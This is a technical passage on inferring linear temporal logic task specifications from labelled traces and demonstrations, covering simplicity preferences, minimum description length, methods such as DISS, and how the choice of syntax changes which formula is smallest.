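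Richer examples help in some of these cases. The infinite trace {p}{q}{p}{q}... satisfies every rival of F(p and q) but violates F(p and q), so as a negative example it eliminates all the rivals. Ordinary infinite traces are not enough to rule out every rival of F p of the form "p within n steps", so ten Cate and colleagues also consider traces that continue after an infinite stretch, such as infinitely many empty steps followed by p. With these traces, every formula built from XF, "and", "or" and the two constants has a unique characterization, but this no longer holds when "not" is added.

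A more practical device is the schematic example, a pattern that stands for many finite traces. As a positive example, "any number of empty steps, then p" fits F p but none of the "within n steps" rivals. A person could supply this pattern by telling the robot that it doesn't matter how long it takes. Two patterns characterize F(p and q) within all of LTL. The positive one covers traces with a step where both p and q hold, and the negative one covers all other traces, so writing them down amounts to stating the rule in another notation. Ten Cate and colleagues believe that even schematic examples cannot characterize every LTL formula, though they have not proved it.

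### What the preference for size adds

So for most LTL formulas in a rich syntax, the examples alone cannot identify the target, and the learner must also rely on its order of preference. In a syntax with one proposition, the positive traces {p} and {}{}{p} and the negative trace {} rule out every formula of size 1 or 2, including the constant "true", except F p. A learner that returns the smallest consistent formula must therefore return F p. But "p within three steps", "p within four steps" and so on also fit these traces. The learner passes over them because they are longer: "p within n steps" takes 3n − 2 nodes when written out with X and "or", which is seven for three steps.

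The learner can reach the longer rule despite this preference. If the target is "p within three steps", the negative trace {}{}{}{p} eliminates F p, and a few more traces eliminate the other formulas below seven nodes. But until someone supplies that negative trace, the learner drops the deadline.

The characteristic sample constructed above uses up to one trace for each formula no larger than the target, and the number of such formulas grows exponentially with s. ten Cate and colleagues cite a 1972 result by Barzdin and Freivalds showing that a polynomial number of traces can be enough, but neither count includes the length of the traces. To bound the total length, they translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton and use a characteristic sample for the automaton, which gives a doubly exponential bound. Some formulas of size proportional to n need an automaton with at least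 2^(2^n) states, which is over four billion for n = 5, so this method cannot give a better bound in general. They leave open whether a construction that avoids such automata could.

On finite traces, enumerating formulas by size seems to identify the right formula from examples whose total length is exponential in the size bound s, rather than doubly exponential. If two formulas of size at most s are not equivalent, some trace satisfies one but not the other. A nondeterministic automaton, which may choose among several next states, can accept exactly these traces with a number of states exponential in s, and the shortest trace it accepts is no longer than its number of states. Exponentially many traces of at most exponential length are therefore enough to distinguish the right formula from every inequivalent formula of size at most s.

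Some samples must contain exponentially long traces. A formula of modest size can describe a binary counter with n digits that runs from zero to its maximum, and only traces of at least 2^n steps satisfy it. For any learner, either the sample for this formula or the sample for "false" must contain one of these long traces, because otherwise the learner would have to return both formulas when given the two samples combined. These are worst cases, however, and the hazard rule needed five traces, none longer than four steps.

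### Other orders also converge

The proof uses only one property of ordering by size, which is that finitely many formulas come before the target. It therefore works for any list in which every formula has a finite position. For example, one could move "p within twenty steps", which has 58 nodes, to the front and leave the rest in order of size. The new learner guesses this formula first, keeps it until a trace refutes it, and then behaves like the old one. It still identifies every LTL formula in the limit.

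Some orders do prevent convergence. A learner that tries every "p within n steps" before trying F p never gets to F p, because some deadline always fits the examples. Ordering by size can fail in the same way if the syntax has a built-in "within n steps" operator that counts as one node whatever n is. Then infinitely many formulas have size 2, and the first step of the proof fails.

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, notes that almost any initial bias "washes out" as data accumulate. Convergence shows that a preference for simplicity does not prevent a learner from finding the truth, but Kelly points out that it does not show that the preference helps.

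### Kelly's defence: fewer changes of mind

Kelly proposes a stricter test, which counts how often a learner has to retract an answer before settling on the right one. In the main example, a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, but nobody knows how many it will emit or when it will stop. A learner following the simple strategy answers with the number seen so far, and changes that answer at most once per particle.

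Suppose instead that a scientist has seen two particles and answers "three". If no third particle appears for a long time, the scientist must eventually switch to "two", or they would never reach the truth if two is correct. A third particle may then appear and force a return to "three". The scientist has now changed answers twice, while the simple strategy would have changed only once. Kelly argues that any departure from the simple strategy risks an extra reversal like this, and that the simple strategy never does worse than its competitors. *Ockham Random* extends the result to strategies that make random choices.

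Kelly's argument neither assumes nor concludes that the truth is simple. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that it therefore gives no reason to trust what the recommended theory implies about the world. This matters for a robot that has to act on its current formula, because that formula may permit the hazard even if the learner will need few corrections.

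Whether the argument applies to LTL depends on the definition of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives a definition that does not depend on the language used to write the hypotheses. A hypothesis is verifiable if some finite body of evidence rules out all the others. Verifiable hypotheses get rank 0. Once those are removed, the hypotheses that are verifiable among the remainder get rank 1, and so on. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. If every hypothesis eventually gets a rank, then a learner that minimizes changes of mind may conjecture a hypothesis only if it is the uniquely simplest one that fits the evidence, and must otherwise withhold judgment.

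An LTL formula is verifiable exactly when it has a unique characterization, and in full LTL no formula has one. Given any formula and any finite sample, a second formula can agree with the first on every trace except one outside the sample. The procedure therefore stops before it removes anything, and no formula gets a rank. There is also no limit to how many times a convergent learner may have to change its mind, even if it prefers small formulas, because whenever it settles on a formula, the next trace can reveal that the target is a variant. Kelly's own abstract makes a similar exception for the inference of arbitrary computable functions.

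The argument does work for some restricted problems. Suppose the learner knows that the rule is either F p or "p within n steps" for some n. A deadline of n steps is verifiable because a positive trace whose first p is at step n and a negative trace whose first p is at step n + 1 together rule out every other hypothesis. F p is not verifiable, so it has rank 1 and is the simplest hypothesis. It is also shorter than the formula for any deadline of two or more steps, so size and rank mostly agree here.

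A learner guided by size and one that minimizes changes of mind do not always make the same guesses. "p within one step" is just the proposition p, which has size 1, so the learner guided by size starts with p instead of F p. It can also change its answer many times after F p fails. Suppose it has seen a positive trace with the first p at step 2 and then sees a negative trace with the first p at step 101. It now guesses a deadline of two steps. If the true deadline is 100 steps, positive traces with the first p at steps 3, 4, 5 and so on can force it to change its answer 98 times. A learner that minimizes changes of mind would withdraw F p and wait until the traces fixed the deadline, which takes one change.

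Orderings that ignore size can also produce this partial agreement. When infinitely many rivals approximate a formula, as the deadlines approximate F p, any list that gives the formula a finite position puts it ahead of all but finitely many of them. Kelly's argument therefore supports conjecturing F p before conjecturing that p occurs within 50 steps in this restricted problem, but it gives no general reason to prefer formulas with fewer nodes.

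### Who supplies the decisive traces

The convergence proof assumes that the sample contains the decisive traces. In the proof by ten Cate and colleagues, a teacher supplies them. The teacher knows the target formula and the learner's syntax and order of preference, which determine which rival formulas come first. Someone who knows all this could usually give the learner the formula directly. A person who can tell a good run from a bad one but can't write down the rule can label traces, but doesn't know which ones to choose.

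Random sampling eventually produces the decisive traces if each has some chance of occurring. If one of them never occurs, as with {g}{h} when every recorded run stops at the goal, no amount of data helps. Wrong labels can also prevent identification, because a learner that requires a perfect fit permanently rules out the target formula after one mislabeled trace.

The learner also generally can't tell when it has seen enough examples. In full LTL, some inequivalent formula always fits the same sample, so the learner can never confirm its current guess from the data alone. If it had a reliable upper limit on the target's size, it could list every formula up to that limit that fits the sample, and stop once they were all equivalent. Someone who knew that the hazard rule had at most four nodes in the syntax above could stop after the five traces. But it is hard to see how a person would know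 the size of a rule that nobody has yet written as a formula.

Two of those five traces are also negative, and a person who only demonstrates good runs would never supply them.

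## Minimum description length and inference from demonstrated behaviour

When a person demonstrates only good runs, the smallest consistent formula is the constant "true". Excluding that constant from the syntax changes little. If the intended rule is (not h) U g, which means avoiding the hazard h until reaching the goal g, then every run that satisfies it also satisfies F g, which only requires reaching the goal eventually and has two nodes instead of four. More good runs cannot rule out F g, so a learner that returns the smallest consistent formula will leave the hazard out of the rule.

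A different order of preference cannot fully fix this. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites Gold's 1967 proof that no learner can identify every LTL formula on finite traces in the limit from positive examples alone. The deadline rules from the previous section show why. A learner that can identify every rule "p within n steps" will guess a one-step deadline after seeing enough runs with p at the first step, then a two-step deadline after seeing enough further runs with p at step two, and so on. If the runs continue this way, the learner changes its guess forever, although a demonstrator of F p might produce the whole stream. It therefore cannot also identify F p.

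Roy and colleagues instead fix a size limit n and look for a most specific formula within it. A formula is most specific if it fits all the demonstrations and no other formula within the limit fits them while accepting only some of the traces it accepts. Without the limit, the most specific formula would list the demonstrations. In the hazard example with runs of five steps, a limit of four nodes gives (not h) U g once the learner has seen enough runs. A limit of three gives either F g or "h implies g", since neither implies the other.

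They tested two algorithms on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 positive traces of ten steps for each pattern and a limit of ten nodes per formula. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as specific as the original in five cases, and the slower one in three. Some of those formulas may be narrower than the originals, so the faster algorithm recovered at most five of the twelve. The user also has to choose the node limit. Minimum description length is a way to balance shortness against specificity without such a limit.

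### The two-part code

The method treats a formula as a way to compress the data. It picks the formula φ that minimizes

L(φ) + L(D | φ)

where L(φ) is the number of bits needed to write the formula, and L(D | φ) is the number needed to write the data D for a reader who already has the formula. Together these make up a two-part code.

For the first part, a syntax with two propositions and the eight operators used before has ten symbols. Each symbol takes log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, so a formula of size n takes about 3.32n bits. (A code can average a fractional number of bits per symbol by encoding several symbols together.) These lengths depend on the choice of language.

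The second part needs a probability model, which gives each possible data set D a probability P(D | φ) if φ is the task. An efficient code uses −log2 P bits for something with probability P, so L(D | φ) = −log2 P(D | φ), and more probable data sets get shorter codewords.

Minimizing the total is the same as a Bayesian calculation. Give each formula the prior probability P(φ) = 2^(−L(φ)), up to a constant. Then

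L(φ) + L(D | φ) = −log2 [ P(φ) × P(D | φ) ] + a constant

By Bayes' rule, the product in brackets is proportional to the probability of the formula given the data, so the formula with the shortest total description is also the most probable. Unlike the weighted Occam bound, this conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the prior and the model are accurate.

Returning the smallest consistent formula is nearly a special case of minimum description length. Suppose the reader already has the traces and needs only their labels. A consistent formula determines every label, so the second part of the code needs no bits, and the smallest consistent formula has the shortest code among the formulas that fit. An inconsistent formula can still have a shorter total code. Identifying one misclassified trace out of eight takes three bits, which is fewer than a node takes, so a formula with one error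 may have the shorter code if it is at least one node smaller (ignoring the bits needed to say how many errors there are).

When all the labels are positive, they carry no information, so a learner that encodes only the labels will choose "true" or F g. The data term must therefore encode the traces themselves. A formula that allows few traces can then assign each one a higher probability, and so a shorter codeword.

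### How many demonstrations the hazard rule needs

Suppose all runs last five steps and the demonstrator picks uniformly at random from the traces the task allows. If a formula allows N traces, each demonstration takes log2(N) bits to encode. The propositions g and h have four combinations at each step, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible traces.

F g excludes only the 32 traces in which g never holds. The formula "h implies g" has no temporal operator, so it applies only to the first step and excludes a quarter of the traces. (not h) U g requires every step before the first g to be empty. If the first g comes at step i, h may or may not hold at that step and anything may happen afterwards, so there are 2 × 4^(5−i) such traces. Summing over i from 1 to 5 gives 512 + 128 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 682 traces that satisfy the formula.

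| Formula | Size | Traces allowed | Bits for the formula | Bits per demonstration | Shortest total with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F g | 2 | 992 | 6.64 | 9.954 | 1 to 8 demonstrations |
| h implies g | 3 | 768 | 9.97 | 9.585 | 9 to 19 |
| (not h) U g | 4 | 682 | 13.29 | 9.414 | 20 or more |

Moving from F g to "h implies g" adds one node, or 3.32 bits, and saves 0.369 bits per demonstration. The total saving first exceeds the added length at the ninth demonstration, by about a thousandth of a bit. Moving from there to (not h) U g adds another node but saves only 0.171 bits per demonstration, so the saving doesn't exceed the added length until the twentieth.

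From 9 to 19 demonstrations, the winning formula is "h implies g", which is only a consequence of the intended rule, (not h) U g. Any run that satisfies the intended rule also satisfies "h implies g", because the rule allows a robot to start in the hazard only if it is already at the goal. But "h implies g" lets the robot enter the hazard at step two, and it does not require the robot to reach the goal, which F g did require. More data has improved the compression without bringing the learner usefully closer to the instruction.

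Other formulas do not change this sequence much. A formula that is true of every run the rule allows must allow at least 682 traces, so if it has four or more nodes it cannot score better than (not h) U g. Below four nodes, only F g and "h implies g" are competitive. Any other formula can be selected only if it happens to fit the demonstrations while excluding runs that the task permits, which becomes less likely as demonstrations accumulate.

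The Bayesian reading also shows that the intended rule first wins by only a narrow margin. With 20 demonstrations and only these three formulas as candidates, the intended rule has a probability of 50%, and "h implies g" has 47%. The intended rule reaches 95% at 45 demonstrations. By comparison, five well-chosen labelled traces were enough in the previous section.

### A data term in practice

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) compared a data term that rewards specific formulas with one that does not. Its formulas join three kinds of clause with "and": something always holds, a subtask eventually gets done, or one subtask comes before another. An ordering clause has the same form as the hazard rule, (not b) U a, meaning that b must not happen before a.

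Their first data term treats each clause as having a 50% chance of holding. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, each extra clause in the longer formula therefore doubles the demonstration's likelihood under that formula relative to the shorter one. Their second term assigns a demonstration the same high likelihood under every formula it satisfies, however little the formula excludes.

In one simulated test, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The term that rewards extra clauses came closer to the complete rule. The other term favoured what Shah and colleagues describe as "simple, non-informative formulas", which is the same drift towards F g in a more complex task. As demonstrations were added, uncertainty did not shrink with this term in the way it did with the first.

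Rewarding specific formulas can also produce rules that are too strict. In a second test, six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times. The true rule required the large plate to come before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With a prior that favoured long chains of subtasks, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. The fork came first in all but four of the demonstrations, but the task did not require this order. With a prior that favoured shorter chains, the true rule was among the five most probable formulas at every sample size tested.

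### From random runs to a person with a goal

People do not pick their demonstrations at random from everything a task allows. Suppose the demonstrator of the hazard rule also stays out of the hazard after reaching the goal. The formula G(not h), "never enter the hazard", allows 32 of the five-step traces, so encoding each demonstration takes 5 bits instead of 9.4. From the first demonstration, it gives a shorter total description than any of the three formulas in the table. The six-node formula "G(not h) and F g", which also requires reaching the goal, overtakes it only at the 218th demonstration and is still stricter than the instruction.

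The surroundings determine whether the extra caution is evidence about the task. If the hazard is far from the goal, a person has no reason to go there afterwards, whatever the rule is. A better data term would therefore measure how likely a person with a given task would be to act this way in this place. Computing it requires a model of how people choose actions and a model of the world that gives the probability of each action leading to each next state.

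Such a model can even learn from failed runs. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives an example in which an agent on a grid tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but fails because wind blows it off course. An observer who sees which moves the agent attempted can still guess the task. A learner that needs a formula consistent with the examples would treat the run as a positive example and rule out the true task.

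### Kasenberg and Scheutz: violations and size

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents an early method of this kind for LTL. Its two objectives are the number of nodes in the formula and how much better the demonstrator follows the formula than an agent acting at random does.

To measure this, Kasenberg and Scheutz define a violation cost, the smallest number of steps one must delete from a run so that the rest satisfies the formula, with later steps counting for less. If the formula is G p and p fails at two steps, one deletes those two. The trivial formula G true gains nothing from having no violations, because a random agent never violates it either. This comparison with a random agent prevents the drift towards formulas that rule out almost nothing.

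They calculated the objective in two ways. The state-based version uses only what happened, while the action-based version uses the expected results of the demonstrator's choices. For each version, they ran a genetic algorithm 20 times to search for formulas of the form G(...), with a population of 100 over 50 generations. They kept the Pareto-efficient formulas, which no other formula in the same run beat on both objectives.

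The first test world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and "notry" never does. The target formula was "G good" (always good). In three ten-step demonstrations, the agent always tried and almost always failed. The state-based version returned the absurd formula "G false" in 18 of 20 runs and the target in the other two. It could return either because the two formulas have the same size and the same score. The action-based version found the target in all 20 runs.

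Even there, five of the runs produced both the target and "G(good or X good)", which has three more nodes and a better explanation score (−0.94 against −0.46, where lower is better). Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice between the two formulas to the designer. On these figures, the target is preferable only if each extra node is penalised by more than about 0.16 points.

In the second test, no penalty per node could have helped. CleaningWorld has a robot vacuum cleaner with a battery, and the target was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The three demonstrations were identical because the environment is deterministic, and the room was still slightly dirty at the end. Both versions returned "G roomClean" and "G F roomClean" in all 20 runs, and never the target.

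| Formula | Size | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean), the target | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 |

"G F roomClean" is shorter than the target and scores slightly better, so it ranks higher under any positive weight on size. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better than the target does, since they lead to identical runs. That is a fair defence if the aim is to predict what the robot does in this world. But if the room could also become clean in another way, for example if the robot waited for a person to clean it, the formulas would no longer be equivalent, because only the target mentions vacuuming.

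The cost of computation was high for such small problems. CleaningWorld has 77 states, and the action-based version took about nine hours on average.

### DISS: surprise plus size

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, came closer to a two-part code. DISS looks for the task φ with the lowest value of

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × h(φ)

The size is the number of bits needed to encode the task. The surprise h(φ) is −ln of the probability that a person with that task would produce the demonstrations, and θ sets its weight. The probability of a task given the demonstrations is then proportional to e^(−U). In the experiments θ was 1. (Since the surprise uses natural logarithms, an exact two-part code would need θ = 1.44.)

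The model of the person calculates values backwards from the end of the run. A complete run is worth λ if it satisfies the task and 0 if it does not. At each choice, the person takes an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value of what follows, averaged over chance events such as wind. A large λ makes mistakes rare. Actions that serve the task equally well are equally probable.

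At a single fork, a person can go straight to a charger or take a detour past a drying tile. If the task is only to reach the charger, both routes succeed, so each has probability one half and the detour has a surprise of 0.69 nats. If the task also requires a visit to the drying tile, the direct route fails. With λ = 10, the detour then has a probability of 99.995%, so its surprise falls by about 0.69 nats, or one bit, to almost zero. One fork would not justify much extra detail in the task, but a long detour can contain many such choices.

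There are far too many tasks to calculate U for each. DISS searches by inventing labeled examples:

1. It picks a small automaton consistent with the examples so far, starting with none.
2. It works out where the demonstrator's choices are most surprising under that task, and finds another path that branches off nearby.
3. It gives that path the opposite label from the one the current task gives it, if this would make the demonstrations less surprising, and repeats the process with the new example.

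In the fork example, step 3 would mark the direct route as a negative example. DISS supplies the negative examples that the demonstrator left out, but it guesses them from the model of the person. DISS sometimes goes back to an earlier set of examples so that one bad guess does not ruin the search.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues represented tasks as deterministic finite automata (DFAs) instead of LTL formulas. Their experiments used one 8 × 8 grid, where wind pushed the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a recharge tile, and if it touched water, it had to visit a drying tile before recharging. In the first experiment, their algorithm, DISS, was given two complete, unlabeled demonstrations and had to infer the whole task. In the second, it was given one incomplete demonstration and the rules about lava and the recharge tile.

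DISS found automata with lower U, and found them sooner, than a search in order of size or a version of DISS that chose its branching points at random. The second experiment took fewer than six iterations. The running times differed less:

| Method | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 s | 353 s |
| DISS with random branching points | 764 s | 464 s |
| Search in order of size | 617 s | 820 s |

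In both experiments, the most probable automaton included the rule about drying off but was not equivalent to the true task. Many of the alternatives had exactly the same U, and the two automata differed from the true task on runs that hardly ever matter in this grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour where the person demonstrates them, only prior knowledge can separate them. For example, nobody can learn that the agent should avoid lava from demonstrations in a grid without lava.

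The results are good evidence that the search works, since the methods it was compared with minimized the same quantity. They are weaker evidence that minimizing this quantity finds the right task, because the experiments cover only one task on one map. The learner also ignored blank tiles and merged repeated tiles of the same colour, which helped it by favouring automata that do not count steps.

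### Later work on demonstrations

Later researchers have kept some parts of these two methods and dropped others. *L*LM* (2024) uses DISS as a component and adds a description of the task in ordinary language, so that the demonstrations can resolve ambiguities in the description.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, use no size penalty. They first find sub-goals by looking for situations that recur across demonstrations, such as a block being in its final place. Their automaton has one state for each set of completed sub-goals that occurs in the demonstrations, and the probability of each transition comes from how often demonstrators made it. A robot then follows the most common choice at each state. The automaton records what people prefer as well as what they allow, but it may omit an order of sub-goals that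 nobody demonstrated, even if the task permits it.

Fahim and colleagues (July 2026) still use size, looking for a minimal LTL formula when sensors may have recorded some propositions wrongly. They replace each trace with a group of similar traces and require the formula to fit at least one from each group. This deals with recording errors, whereas DISS deals with errors by the demonstrator.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show what trajectories a learner needs in order to recover a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a task with several stages. The learner sees only the states and the agent's policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Letting the learner request extensions of particular trajectories reduces the data it needs.

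### Goals and planning: Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

DISS takes the way people plan as given and infers only the task. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to infer both the task and the way people plan.

A person can be modelled as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer knows the person's policy π completely and wants to find the pair that produced it. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

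Without further assumptions, R could be anything, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Observing more behaviour cannot help, since the observer already knows all of it. The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. But the following pairs are also compatible with π, and simplicity does not exclude them:

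| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere: the person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever action π takes, 0 for all others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever action π takes, 0 for all others |
| Does what the person's real planner would do for the opposite reward | The opposite of what the person really wants |

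Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. These pairs are nearly as simple as possible because a short program can compute π by running the simplest compatible pair's planner on its reward function, and another short program can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If these conversions add at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. For the last row, the conversion consists of two minus signs, so the complexity of the reversed pair is within c bits of the real pair's.

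The result requires a programming language in which the conversions are short. It would not hold in a language designed to write the real pair as a single character and every other pair as a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. But designing a language that favours the real pair requires already knowing that pair, so it can't help someone who is trying to infer it.

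They also conjecture that the real pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanation. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate, and a full description of the planner would have to capture them accurately. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The description would also have to settle people's disagreements about which choices are rational.

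The conjecture is plausible for human behaviour as a whole. It is less convincing for someone steering a robot across a small grid, where "plans well and follows (not h) U g" may be the shortest explanation of the behaviour. The theorem still applies, but it shows only that the explanations differ in description length by at most c bits.

### The price of assuming a planner

The temporal methods avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. DISS shows why this matters. In its model, a run has value λ if it satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the search could also consider people who pursue their task backwards, with −λ in place of λ. Such a person with the task "not φ" would value a run at 0 if it satisfies φ and at −λ otherwise. These are the original values minus λ, and subtracting a constant from every outcome's value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The demonstrations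 would therefore be equally surprising whether they came from a competent person who wants φ or a perverse one who wants "not φ".

Size would hardly separate a task from its negation. In LTL, "not φ" adds one node, and negating a DFA only requires swapping its accepting and rejecting states. In DISS, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out the perverse explanation by setting λ to 10. Likewise, Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that demonstrators break their own rule less often than a random agent would. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because they define what counts as roughly rational and cannot come from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal ones will be enough, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

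The drawback is that systematic mistakes end up in the inferred task. DISS allows for occasional errors, but it treats them as random. Suppose a driver always takes the detour past the drying tile because they wrongly believe that the direct route is closed. Each run then strengthens the wrong conclusion that visiting the drying tile is part of the task. The same problem arises with the demonstrator who stays out of the hazard after reaching the goal. A planner model can discount this if the hazard is simply out of the way, but if the person avoids it from habit, the model cannot distinguish the habit from a rule.

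Modelling the planner more realistically does not necessarily solve the problem. Behavioural research suggests that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, which can lead them to make a plan and then abandon it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even when an agent is known to discount this way, its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about its reward function to determine its best policy. Reward functions are a much larger class than short temporal formulas, so considering only a few candidate formulas might remove some of this ambiguity, but doing so would add an assumption about what the person wants.

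## How the choice of syntax changes which formula is smallest

All the methods so far measure length in a fixed notation, and changing the notation can change which formula is shortest. Suppose a sample has one positive trace, {p}{p}{p}, and one negative trace, {p}{p}{}. If G is a basic operator, the smallest consistent formula is "always p" (G p), which has size 2. No other formula of size 1 or 2 fits, because p, X p and F p are true on both traces and "not p" is false on both.

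Logicians often define LTL with fewer basic operators and treat the rest as abbreviations. Suppose that only not, or, X and U are basic. Then G p is short for "not (true U (not p))", and "true" for "p or not p". Written out in full, "always p" becomes

not ((p or not p) U (not p))

This formula has 8 nodes in its syntax tree, or 5 if repeated subformulas count once. The shorter formula not (p U (not p)) means the same and has 5 nodes, or 4 with repeats counted once. But X X p, which means "p holds at the third step", also fits the sample and has 3 nodes on either count. No other formula of up to 3 nodes in this syntax fits, so the learner now returns X X p.

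The two answers disagree on {p}{}{p}, which satisfies X X p and violates G p. If p means "the robot is inside the permitted area", this is a run in which the robot leaves the area and comes back. They also disagree on {p}{p}, which satisfies G p but has no third step. Both syntaxes can express the same rules, so the difference comes entirely from which operators count as one node. Neider and Gavran also define F and G as abbreviations, but their program can use each as a single node, so "always p" would contain two nodes.

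### Basic operators and the hazard rule

The same thing can happen with the hazard rule. Five labeled traces were enough to make (not h) U g, "stay out of the hazard until reaching the goal", the only smallest consistent formula. If the syntax has weak until, W, instead of U, the same five traces make (not h) W g the only smallest consistent formula. W does not require its second part ever to hold, so this formula accepts the trace {}{}{}, in which the robot avoids the hazard but never reaches the goal, whereas (not h) U g rejects it.

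Each syntax can express both readings, but the formulas differ in size. With U, the weak reading can be written as (F h) implies ((not h) U g), which has 7 nodes. With W, the strong reading becomes ((not h) W g) and F g, which also has 7. All five traces reach the goal, so they contain no evidence about a robot that never does. The choice of basic operator therefore determines which reading has the smaller formula, and a syntax with both operators would leave a tie.

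Removing an operator can also help the learner. One of the five traces was needed only to eliminate "(X h) implies g". Without "implies" in the syntax, that formula needs a fifth node, so four traces are enough.

### Ways of counting nodes

Neider and Gavran illustrate their way of counting with (p U G q) or (F G q), which has 8 nodes as a tree and 6 when the two copies of G q share a node. (It only illustrates the counting, since it is equivalent to F G q.) Sharing favours formulas with repetitive structure, and this can change the winner. Suppose that the syntax has only X and "and", and the sample is:

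- positive: {p}{p}{p}{}{}{p}
- negative: {}{p}{p}{}{}{}, {p}{}{p}{}{}{} and {p}{p}{}{}{}{}

A consistent formula must require p either at step six or at all of the first three steps. The formula for step six has 6 nodes as a tree and 6 distinct subformulas. The formula for the first three steps, p and X(p and X p), has 7 nodes but only 5 distinct subformulas. So the step-six formula is smallest if size is the number of nodes, but the other is smallest if size is the number of distinct subformulas.

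Negation raises a similar question. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, allow "not" only in front of propositions, and count p and "not p" as one node each. This makes prohibitions cheaper. Take a good run {}{}{g} and a bad run {}{h}{}. On the ordinary count, "reach the goal" (F g) is the only smallest consistent formula, because "never enter the hazard" (G not h) costs one node more. If "not h" is a single node, the two rules tie at size 2, along with "no hazard at step two". Other negations become more expensive. "Not (p U q)" has 4 nodes normally, but with "not" confined to propositions and no further operators it becomes

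(G not q) or ((not q) U ((not p) and (not q)))

which has 8 nodes even though each negated proposition counts as one.

The same learner limits how deeply temporal operators may nest, because formulas with a depth above 3 are hard to interpret. In the wastebin example, a limit of 3 would exclude X X X X office, which fitted the examples by coincidence and has depth 4. It would still allow the intended rule, F(office and F X container) and G(not wet), which has depth 3.

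Operators can also be given different weights. *LTL learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) lets the user assign a positive whole number to each operator, measures a formula's size by adding up these weights, and notes that a high weight keeps an operator out of the result. In the opening example without G, suppose that X has weight 3 and every other node has weight 1. Then X X p has size 7 and not (p U (not p)) has size 5, so the learner goes back to the second formula, which means "always p". The weights are a form of prior knowledge, like the code lengths in the earlier sections, and someone has to choose them.

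Researchers who translate formulas into automata sometimes use a size measure that would be a poor guide for a learner. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) defines size as the number of distinct subformulas that are either temporal or a single proposition, possibly negated, so "and" and "or" don't add to the size. If the traces have seven steps and three propositions, each clause in the mechanical list of first differences from the first section consists of up to six X operators and a proposition or its negation. There are only 42 such clauses, and each adds at most one new subformula, so the list's size is at most 42 however many traces it describes. Preferring small formulas would then do little to stop overfitting on large samples.

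### Which propositions exist

The recorded propositions matter as much as the operators. If the log stores s, "the robot is safe", instead of h, the hazard rule shrinks from 4 nodes to 3 because it can be written as s U g. If a sensor reports "the robot is in the hazard and has not yet reached the goal" as a single proposition e, then G(not e) expresses the weak reading of the rule in 3 nodes. If the log doesn't record whether the floor was wet, no formula can include that condition.

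Adding a proposition can give a short formula to a rule that was previously inexpressible. LTL cannot express "p at every second step", because it cannot count modulo two. With a proposition "even" that holds at every second step, the rule is G(even implies p), which has 4 nodes. An engineer who adds such a time stamp to a log changes which rules have short formulas, perhaps without intending to.

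### Past operators

The examples so far reorder short formulas, but between some languages the difference in length grows without limit. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen proved this in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (2002) for LTL with and without operators that refer to earlier steps. One such operator is "once" (O), where O a means that a holds now or held at some earlier step. Their example of its use is G(alarm implies O problem), which means that whenever the alarm rings, there is a problem then or there was one earlier. The weak reading of the hazard rule has the same form, G(h implies O g), and takes 5 nodes instead of 7.

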